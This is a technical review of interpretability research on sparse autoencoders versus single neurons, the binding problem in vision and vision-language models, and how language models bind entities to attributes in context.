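In large models, the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct matters a great deal. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's residual stream with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction typically reduced next-token prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing an answer through several layers of learned features requires several such replacements. Researchers can instead add the missing part back as an "error" term, which preserves the network's output but attributes some of it to a vector that nobody can label.

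Another problem is that the features depend on the dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list *splitting* and *absorption* among the known faults. In splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature, such as "dog", with several narrower ones, such as individual breeds, so the number of features found depends partly on the dictionary's size.

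The penalty causes absorption. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length one. Describing a dog with both entries gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using a single entry that points along their sum gives a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a dictionary whose "animal" entry is active for cats and horses but not for dogs. An attribution in terms of these entries would then give "animal" no credit for an answer about a dog, even if the network had used the animal direction to produce it.

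*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes sparse autoencoders among the methods that produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. This is probably because random weights still preserve much of what distinguishes one input from another, so some directions will match properties of the text. A sensible label for a direction is therefore weak evidence that training produced the direction or that the network uses it. The features have also not been especially useful in practice. *Methodological disaster zone* cites the finding that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models.

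The method also assumes that features are directions, and that a longer step in a direction means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These results show that the later layers can treat a direction in a very nonlinear way. However, Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary activations behave this way.

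Even a perfect dictionary would leave some of the problem, because layers would still write and read the features through a space with too few dimensions, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Two features that never appear together could then have a strong connection that has no effect on the network's behaviour.

### Whether people find directions easier to recognize than units

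Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested whether people find learned directions clearer than single units. They chose 80 units from ResNet50, an image classifier. For each unit, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to break the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Like a sparse autoencoder, non-negative matrix factorization rewrites activations as sums of directions.

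Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people and analyzed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a direction, nine that barely activated it, and two new images. They had to pick the new image that belonged with the strongly activating set, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment | Directions | Single units |
|---|---|---|
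| Natural images | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Natural images, with similar subjects in both sets | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Natural images plus synthetic ones | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The second experiment was meant to prevent people from succeeding by noticing, for example, that one set was all monkeys. Directions did better than units in all three experiments, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. Ablating a direction also lowered the classifier's logit more than ablating a unit did, except in the earliest block of layers. However, a direction can involve many units, so part of that difference may come from removing more of the layer.

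The gap is real but modest, and single units scored well above chance, which would be surprising if they were arbitrary mixtures. Colin and colleagues also caution that the task measures how visually coherent a set of images is, which is only a loose proxy for whether someone understands the feature.

### The case that single units were readable all along

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had given up on single units too early, and presented the thesis as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which studies the insides of neural networks, and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition.

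In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog units. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature across those units so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Almost no units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, units covered broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, instead of the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

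The evidence for language models is more preliminary. A unit's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what is considered one job. For instance, a unit for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

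Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by *recursive generalization*, in which a unit starts responding during training to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the unit polysemantic. If features instead share a unit only because they rarely interfere, as in superposition, there should be no chain of related steps between them.

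Someone looking for a link between two features can find one in almost any pair. Tracking the order in which a unit's features appear during training is a better test than looking for links afterwards, and Cammarata did this for some of the hardest units to interpret in a retrained InceptionV1. An independent count of related features across many units, with the criteria for "related" fixed beforehand, would be more convincing.

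Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly avoid this difficulty in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. They group a unit's activations by which earlier units drive it and which later ones use it, instead of by whether the texts look alike. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most units had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short description of a unit, an AI judge could distinguish passages where the unit fired from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

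Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each token raised one model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of MLP units, and the 92.2% is a share of only the units in the groups chosen for that token.

### Replies to the challenge

That last result looks less striking in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the units' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens before the units process them. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model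 that Tigges and colleagues used, and the 90% estimate has yet to be tested.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results came from. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on gibberish, jailbreaks, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and unusual behaviour is where explanations would be most valuable.

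*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what units add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, because it activates on questions about who wrote a Gospel and about the password cracker John the Ripper, but it promotes the name "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once. This does not mean that 99% of units only ever add one concept, because a unit can add different concepts on different inputs. Attributing a single answer depends on what a unit did on that one input, so this figure is more relevant than a count of the concepts each unit adds across all inputs.

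Even if MLP units are readable, there could be superposition elsewhere in the network. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts something like it in the residual stream but not in MLP units, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs compression more. This fits the toy model, whose hidden layer has no privileged basis and so resembles the residual stream more than an MLP. If Linsefors is right, the triangle's lessons still apply to any method that scores single numbers in the residual stream.

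### What attribution would gain

If Cammarata is right about MLP units, researchers could attribute outputs to parts of the original network without training a second model for every layer. They would not have to account for reconstruction error or for the risk that a feature had split or been absorbed because of the dictionary's size.

Arora and colleagues tested whether a small set of MLP units could account for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They scored every MLP unit by its effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-scoring units, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. Keeping about 200 units preserved nearly all of the difference, and about as many sparse autoencoder features were needed to do the same.

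Earlier comparisons used the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status. Arora and colleagues instead used the units inside the MLP, which reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. With Integrated Gradients, these units still did slightly worse than autoencoder features, but the gap closed with an attribution method that holds the network's nonlinear parts fixed. So some of the apparent advantage of autoencoder features came from the attribution method used in the comparison.

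These sentences follow simple templates, and the question is narrow. The job is much larger when the aim is to preserve all of a model's predictions, as Gemma 3's 286,000 units per token show, even if every unit has a clear label. Readable units are also not always the best tool for a practical task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single units generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

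The scores would still depend on the baseline. In their main experiment, Arora and colleagues compared each unit's activation with its value on a matching sentence, such as one with "manager" in place of "managers". A unit that helps the model choose a verb rather than another kind of word, but responds equally to both sentences, therefore gets no credit.

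## The binding problem and how vision models meet it

Suppose a layer of an image network has four units, which detect red, blue, squares and circles. A picture of a red square and a blue circle turns on all four, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. Later layers therefore can't distinguish the two pictures from these activations alone. The *binding problem* is how to represent which features belong to the same object, as well as which features are present.

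The binding problem remains even when every unit is easy to interpret. Each of the four units has a single clear meaning, but someone who had labelled them all correctly still wouldn't know what was in the picture.

Frank Rosenblatt, an early builder of neural networks, pointed out the binding problem in 1961. His example, as von der Malsburg retells it in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, has four neurons. Two respond to shapes anywhere in view, one to triangles and the other to squares. The other two respond to any object in the upper half and any object in the lower half, respectively. An output neuron should fire when there is a square in the upper half, so the obvious wiring makes it fire when "square" and "upper" are both active. This works for one object at a time. But if there is a triangle in the upper half and a square in the lower half, all four neurons are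 active and the output neuron fires wrongly. Covering either shape would stop it from firing, so an ablation test would correctly attribute the wrong output to both shapes.

Von der Malsburg calls this merging of several objects' features the superposition catastrophe, which is distinct from the superposition hypothesis. People make the same kind of mistake when they see a picture too briefly.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, divide the problem into three parts. Segregation means splitting the raw input into objects, which is hard partly because what counts as an object depends on the task. Representation means keeping each object's features together and apart from the others', so that a red apple and a green pear don't turn into a green apple and a red pear. Composition means using the objects to infer something new,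 such as which of two is larger. They argued that neural networks had no general way of doing this, because training fixes the weights, which determine most of the routes that information can take. Attention loosens that constraint because the input affects which tokens exchange information. Most of the later evidence comes from transformers.

### Proposed solutions and what they cost

The simplest solution is a unit for every combination, such as one for red squares. With 8 colours and 8 shapes, that takes 64 units instead of 16. With six attributes of ten values each, it takes a million instead of 60. Von der Malsburg points out that the network also has no unit for a new combination until training creates one. Smolensky lists another drawback in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, which is that similar things get unrelated codes.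 If red squares and red circles have separate units, the network has to relearn for one whatever it has learned about the other.

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) proposes multiplying patterns instead. The *tensor product* of two vectors is their outer product, the same operation that stores a pair in an associative memory, but here the products are activations rather than weights.

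For example, let red be (2, 1), blue (1, 2), a square (1, 1) and a circle (1, −1). A red square and a blue circle give

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

while a blue square and a red circle give

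$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two scenes now have different codes. Adding the patterns without multiplying them would give (3, 3) for the colours and (2, 0) for the shapes in both scenes. Multiplying the first scene's matrix by half the square's vector, (½, ½), recovers the square's colour. The first row gives 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2 and the second gives 3 × ½ − 1 × ½ = 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for red. No unit stands for "red square". The two units on the left have the value 3 in both scenes, so only the values of the two on the right depend on which colour goes with which shape.

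This readout is exact only if the shape vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In two dimensions, at most two vectors can be linearly independent. If a third shape with the vector (1, 0) is added to the scene, the reading for the square will include half of that shape's colour. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation, because accuracy declines gradually as shapes are added. Each shape can also have only one colour, so representing two squares of different colours would require binding each colour to something other than shape, such as position. The main drawback is size, since binding three attributes of 100 numbers each takes a million units.

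If each position or object has a single unit of its own in place of a vector, the tensor product turns into a set of *slots*, which are separate groups of units for separate objects. Greff and colleagues compare four ways of deciding which object goes into which slot:

| What decides the slot | Cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing fixed in advance | Identical slots have to avoid all taking the same object |
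| Order in time | Later steps can't reach all the objects at once without extra machinery |
| Location in the image | An object that moves may change slots and lose its identity |
| Category | Two objects of one category can't have separate slots |

Synchrony needs no extra units. The neurons for "red" and "square" fire at the same moment, and those for "blue" and "circle" fire together at another. Any group can form immediately, but the groups have to fire one after another, so few of them fit into the fraction of a second in which people react. Von der Malsburg suggests that the brain may use synchrony as a stopgap in new situations and build dedicated circuits for groupings that prove useful. In artificial networks, firing times don't suit the usual training methods. Some researchers have instead used units with complex numbers as values, where the size shows how strongly a feature is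 present and the angle shows its group. Two red objects are a problem for this code, because a single "red" unit would need two angles.

### Measuring binding in bits

All of these are designs. To find out how much binding an ordinary trained network achieves without one, researchers needed a definition that doesn't assume any particular code. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe a scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code $F$ records which features are present anywhere in the scene, and the object code $O$ records which objects are present, where an object is a combination of features. If $Z$ is the network's representation of the scene, its *binding information* is

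$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects beforehand, in bits, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known.

Knowing the features already narrows down the objects, so Huang and colleagues also define a version that subtracts what the representation reveals about features:

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

In a simple example, there are four equally likely pictures, each with one square and one circle. Two pictures use red and blue, and two use red and green, with each pair of colours appearing in both arrangements. Identifying the picture takes 2 bits, one for the pair of colours and one for the arrangement. Units that only detect features supply the first bit, so $I(O;Z)$ is 1 even though they bind nothing. Their feature information is also 1, so the second measure is correctly 0.

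Huang and colleagues estimated these quantities with probes. A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so in principle the estimate of $I(O;Z)$ can only be too low. The estimate conditioned on features can be too high or too low, because it also subtracts an estimate.

The experiment used DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of patches and keeps a spatial token for each patch, plus a summary token for the whole image. Each test image contained 18 non-overlapping coloured shapes, drawn from 64 possible combinations of colour and shape. Identifying the objects took 39.9 bits, of which the features accounted for 7.0.

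| Tokens | Probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary | Quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary | Deep network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| All spatial | Attention | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

A linear probe, which can only add up activations, detected almost no binding in the summary token beyond what the features explain. A quadratic probe, which multiplies pairs of activations, detected nearly as much as a deep network did. Huang and colleagues then restricted the quadratic probe to multiplying one set of readings for an object's colour by another for its shape. They used the same colour readings for every object of that colour, and the same shape readings for every object of that shape. These restrictions lost only 2.4 bits. Much of the binding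 in the summary token therefore seems to have a structure like Smolensky's, with products of colour and shape.

The 92.2% result for the spatial tokens shows only that the network preserved the information in a form that one simple attention step can extract. The raw pixels hold all 39.9 bits by this definition, since they determine which objects are present. The attention probe learns which patches to attend to, and its highest weight almost always fell on the object in question. The objects don't overlap, so location alone keeps them apart, as in a slot. The summary token is a harder test because the network has to preserve the binding while compressing a whole scene into one vector.

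Binding also got worse when objects hid one another. For rendered scenes of solid shapes, Huang and colleagues combined the summary token with the average of the spatial tokens. The combined representation held 58.7% of the binding information, conditioned on features, when the camera was high and 45.0% when it was low and the objects overlapped most.

### Which patches belong together

There is evidence that a vision model both contains and uses a related signal, which indicates whether two image patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to detect this signal in ordinary photographs. The best probe was right for 90.2% of pairs in DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It too relied on products of activations. When Li and colleagues removed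 the signal from the activations, the model did worse at other tasks and at its own training objective.

Probe results depend on how the model was trained. The same kind of probe reached 84.2% on a transformer trained with image labels, but only 76.3% on MAE, a transformer of similar size trained to fill in missing patches.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, shows that such averages hide a decline with distance. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probe gave pairs of patches from the same large object an average probability of 0.74 of belonging together if they were within three patches of each other, and 0.50 if they were more than 22 apart. Some decline is expected, because nearby patches tend to look alike.

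At each model's best layer, the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less accurate at separating two different objects when they were of the same class, such as two chairs. The gap was only 5 to 6 points for a simple measure of how similar the patches' activations are, so resemblance alone doesn't explain the probe's gap. Li and colleagues had found that their probe did better than one based on class labels and could separate overlapping deer in a photograph. Both results can be right if the signal mixes an object's identity with its class.

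### Why CLIP confuses colours and shapes

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image into one vector and a caption into another, and scores how well they match by the angle between them. It recognizes colours and shapes reliably but often fails to identify which colour belongs to which shape. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on choosing between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped. On three sets of synthetic images, it chose correctly 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

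The missing information is in the vectors, though. Linear probes trained on images alone or on captions alone identified the attribute of a given object in 95% to 100% of cases, including combinations absent from the probes' training data. Chance accuracy, 12% to 25%, is too low a baseline, because probes reached 66% for images and 85% for text even on encoders that Koishigarina and colleagues had trained to indicate which attributes were present without linking them to objects.

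To explain the gap between probing and matching, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked at how CLIP builds the vector for a scene. They found that it is close to a sum of one vector per object:

$$f(x) \approx u_{o_1} + u_{o_2},$$

where $u_o$ is the average vector of all scenes that contain object $o$. For captions, this sum explains 90% of the variation between scenes ($R^2 = 0.90$), or 92% with separate averages for each position. For images in one of the synthetic sets, the figures are 75% and 84%. Part of this comes from the architecture, since encoders with random weights reached 47% and 69% for captions and 47% and 53% for images.

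A sum of objects preserves binding only if the object vectors aren't themselves simple sums. If the vector for a red square were just "red" plus "square", both of our scenes would add up to red + blue + square + circle. So the binding must lie in a remainder $e$ that is specific to the combination:

$$u_{\text{red square}} = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{square}} + e_{\text{red square}}.$$

Uselis and colleagues tested this by subtracting the colour and shape vectors from CLIP's image vectors. The accuracy of probes for single attributes fell from 94% to 5%, while that of probes for whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both to 2% or less.

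This helps explain why matching fails. The right caption and the swapped caption have the same colour and shape parts, so almost all the difference between their scores has to come from the remainders. If the image encoder's remainder for "red square" points in a direction unrelated to the text encoder's, the choice between captions is close to chance. A probe doesn't have this problem, because it learns the remainders of one encoder and never compares them with the other's.

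The two encoders would be more likely to agree if each computed its remainders by a simple rule, because a rule learned from some combinations would apply to the rest. Uselis and colleagues therefore trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right attributes, with over 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the objects. But they contained the right objects at most 20% of the time for the image encoder, and only slightly more often for the text encoder. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's *binding function*, its mapping from attributes to scene vectors, is highly complex and may amount to memorizing each combination separately.

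This can't be a complete explanation. Koishigarina and colleagues considerably improved CLIP's matching by applying one linear transformation to all its caption vectors. They trained the transformation on captions with swapped attributes, and the gains extended to several benchmarks of real images. A single transformation probably couldn't line up so many of the remainders if the two sets had nothing in common.

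The design does not make this failure inevitable. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with up to two objects, then tested them on scenes made entirely of new objects. With 400 possible objects, the encoders had to be trained on about half of them to recognize new ones reliably. With 125,000, increasing the training share from 30% to 40% raised accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect. In most of these experiments, the "images" were lists of tokens, but encoders trained on pixels behaved similarly.

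The successful models had learned to multiply. To see why this helps, suppose each attribute is one number, with red and square equal to 1 and blue and circle equal to −1. Adding all four numbers gives 0 for both scenes. Multiplying within each object and then adding gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 for the red square and blue circle, and (−1) × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −2 for the blue square and red circle. New combinations of attributes use the same numbers, so the rule also applies to objects that weren't in the training data.

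The formula that best fitted the trained models multiplies across both objects:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_{i,k} u_{k,c_{ik}} + \prod_{i,k} v_{i,k,c_{ik}},$$

where $c_{ik}$ is the value of attribute $k$ for object $i$, and the product multiplies vectors entry by entry. The vectors $v$ have to differ between the first object and the second, since otherwise the product would be the same for both scenes. Across about 500 models, those that this formula fitted well also tended to be the ones that recognized new objects. Fitted to CLIP itself, it recovered the attributes but almost none of the objects.

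### Errors in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, usually pass all the spatial tokens to a language model, so they can keep information that a summary token loses. They still make binding errors. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 9,580 questions, such as what colour the leftmost car is, about groups of three to six similar objects. Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the answer for another object in the group 5.79% of the time, Qwen3-VL-Plus 9.31%, and the five open models between 13.65% and 34.01%.

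In about 80% of these errors, the answer came from an object next to the right one, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of competition between neighbours. But most of the groups had only three objects, so choosing another object at random would select a neighbour about 60% of the time.

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) traces how one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, binds features when it answers correctly. As the model completes a caption, some attention components in layers 18 to 21 compute the position of the object to describe next. Others, mostly in later layers, use that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape. Position therefore acts as a tag that links the object's features, much as language models tag names and attributes in text. Assouel and colleagues then swapped the position information of two objects in the vectors that attention uses to find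 patches. When asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the other's colour 93% to 99% of the time.

Finding an object by its features is harder, because objects with features in common have overlapping codes. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) compared the codes for coloured letters in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two ideal patterns, one where letters that share a colour or a shape have partly similar codes, and one where every combination of colour and shape has its own code. The similarities between the model's codes correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second.

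A rough calculation shows how overlapping codes can draw attention away from a target, since attention weights each patch by the exponential of its score. Suppose the target is a green T among 49 other letters, each either green or a T but not both, and every matching feature adds 3 to the score. The target gets a weight of $e^6 \approx 403$ and each distractor $e^3 \approx 20$, so the target receives 29% of the attention. If the codes didn't overlap and the distractors scored 0, it would receive 89%. In the real model, Haputhanthri and colleagues found that attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

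They reduced the interference by training the model to point to the objects one at a time, writing down each one's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. Like synchrony, this separates the objects in time. After training on images with up to 10 objects, the pointing version could still count 11 to 15, whereas a version that answered directly fell to 0% accuracy on the larger counts. With real photographs, pointing also helped the model count more objects than it had seen in training, but both versions struggled even with counts included in their training.

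## How language models bind names to attributes in context

Suppose a language model reads "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome; where does Bob live?" To answer correctly, the model must carry the pairing of Bob with Rome in its activations to the point where it answers. Theweights can't supply the answer, as they do for the location of the Eiffel Tower, because training never covered this particular Bob. Detecting which names and cities are in the prompt isn't enough either, because that doesn't link Bob to Rome rather than Paris.

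A language model could link "Bob" to "Rome" in several ways. The activation at "Rome" could include a copy of "Bob". The model could pick the city closest to "Bob" in the text. Or the name and the city could carry the same tag, so that the model can look up Bob's tag and find the city that matches. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) presents evidence for shared tags, which it calls *binding IDs*.

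### Binding IDs

In their account, each activation is a sum of two vectors, one for the word and one for the tag:

$$z_{\text{Bob}} = f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(2), \qquad z_{\text{Rome}} = f_A(\text{Rome}) + b_A(2).$$

"Alice" and "Paris" carry the tag vectors $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$, which depend on the pair's number but not on the name or the city. Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, with prompts that said which country's capital each of two people lived in.

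The first test used activation patching. It ran the model on a second prompt, "Carol lives in Madrid, Dave lives in Oslo", and copied the activation at "Oslo" over the one at "Rome" in the first prompt. When asked about Bob, the model then answered "Oslo". If the model had relied on a copied name, the new activation would have linked "Oslo" to Dave, and no city would have matched the question about Bob.

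The second test ruled out closeness in the text as the basis for binding. LLaMA applies position information separately in each attention step, so Feng and Steinhardt could change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation. When they gradually swapped the apparent positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed. Moving the cities had a small effect, which favoured whichever city came later, no matter who the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it when they compute accuracy.

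The third test changed the tags directly. Subtracting the average first-city activation from the average second-city activation cancels the cities and leaves $b_A(2) - b_A(1)$. Adding this difference at "Paris" and subtracting it at "Rome" should swap the two tags, so that the model pairs Bob with Paris. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original pairs.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
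|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Cities only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and cities | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or more, so the reversals didn't come from just disturbing the activations. In the last row, the two exchanges cancel out, which shows that accuracy depends on whether the tags match.

The tags also work across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt tested this with three pairs, replacing the tags with ones from other kinds of prompt. Accuracy was 80% with tags from sentences about favourite foods and 87% with tags from prompts that listed all the names before all the countries, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. In one exception, a related model, Tulu-13B, stored each option's letter directly with the option's text on a multiple-choice task, much like the copying scheme.

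### Where the tags come from

The tags seem to come largely from order of mention. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama2-7B prompts that listed the contents of seven lettered boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H. They found a direction in the middle layers along which the boxes were arranged in order of appearance. Shifting the activation for "Z" one step along this direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and shifting it two steps made it answer "map". Some shifts repeated or skipped an item, because each place in the order covers a range of values.

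Order of mention differs from token position. Adding "I will find out that" to the start of the text shifts every token but leaves Box Z as the first box mentioned. This difference also explains how an order-based tag can pass the test of moving the names, since the activations already contain their tags before the names are moved.

One number per name-attribute pair is not enough when a text gives several facts about each person, such as where Jose was born and where he lives now. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found a grid in the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct, with one direction for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations. They moved a city's activation around this grid, and the model favoured that city most when its activation was in the original cell.

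### Three mechanisms in longer lists

Retrieving an attribute by the order of the pairs works well for two or three pairs but not for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine this *positional* mechanism with two others. The *lexical* mechanism looks up the item bound to the name in the question, and the *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer to the answer's own token.

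The reflexive mechanism exists because these models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include "Tim", so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" with a lexical search. But the activation at "Tim" can't include "tea", which hasn't appeared yet. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model instead uses a pointer to "Tim" that it stored at "tea".

To separate the three, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two prompts:

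- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

| What the copied activation carries | Answer in the first prompt |
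|---|---|
| Positional: "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical: "what goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive: "the token *pie*" | pie |
| None of these | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the copied activation might already contain the answer rather than a pointer to it. The researchers therefore replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which the first prompt doesn't mention. The model did not answer "cod", as expected if the activation held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the activation one layer later, the model did answer "cod".

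With 20 pairs or triples in the list, the positional mechanism determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from positions near the correct one. The lexical mechanism mostly determined the answer instead when the answer came last in its clause, as "Rome" does, and the reflexive mechanism did when it came first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each on two tasks, and checked two of the models on all ten tasks.

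These results are consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's. With only two pairs, exchanging the tags reversed nearly every answer, so any copied names must have had little influence. The copying scheme does matter in longer lists.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote the combination as a formula for the score of the item in place $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

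Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the places that the three mechanisms point to, and each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ is greatest towards the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the place. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the real output probabilities of Gemma-2-2B, where 1 means identical. A model that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all places as equally likely. Much of that shortfall comes from using a single exact position, since the bell curve alone scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on where the answer was in its clause.

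### How training changes the mix

Training on images can make a model rely less on order, even when it answers questions about text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on lists of coloured shapes. A prompt might mention a red circle and a green triangle, assign an item to each shape, and ask which item goes with red. The model relied almost entirely on position. It answered perfectly on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest in its training, but averaged 37.2% on longer ones.

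Buzeta and colleagues then continued training with pictures in place of the written lists, and later mixed text back in. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, and the model now relied mainly on the lexical mechanism, which they call *symbolic* binding. They attribute this to shapes appearing anywhere in a picture, which makes position useless for predicting the answer. Training with a wider range of positions but no images raised accuracy only to 57.5%.

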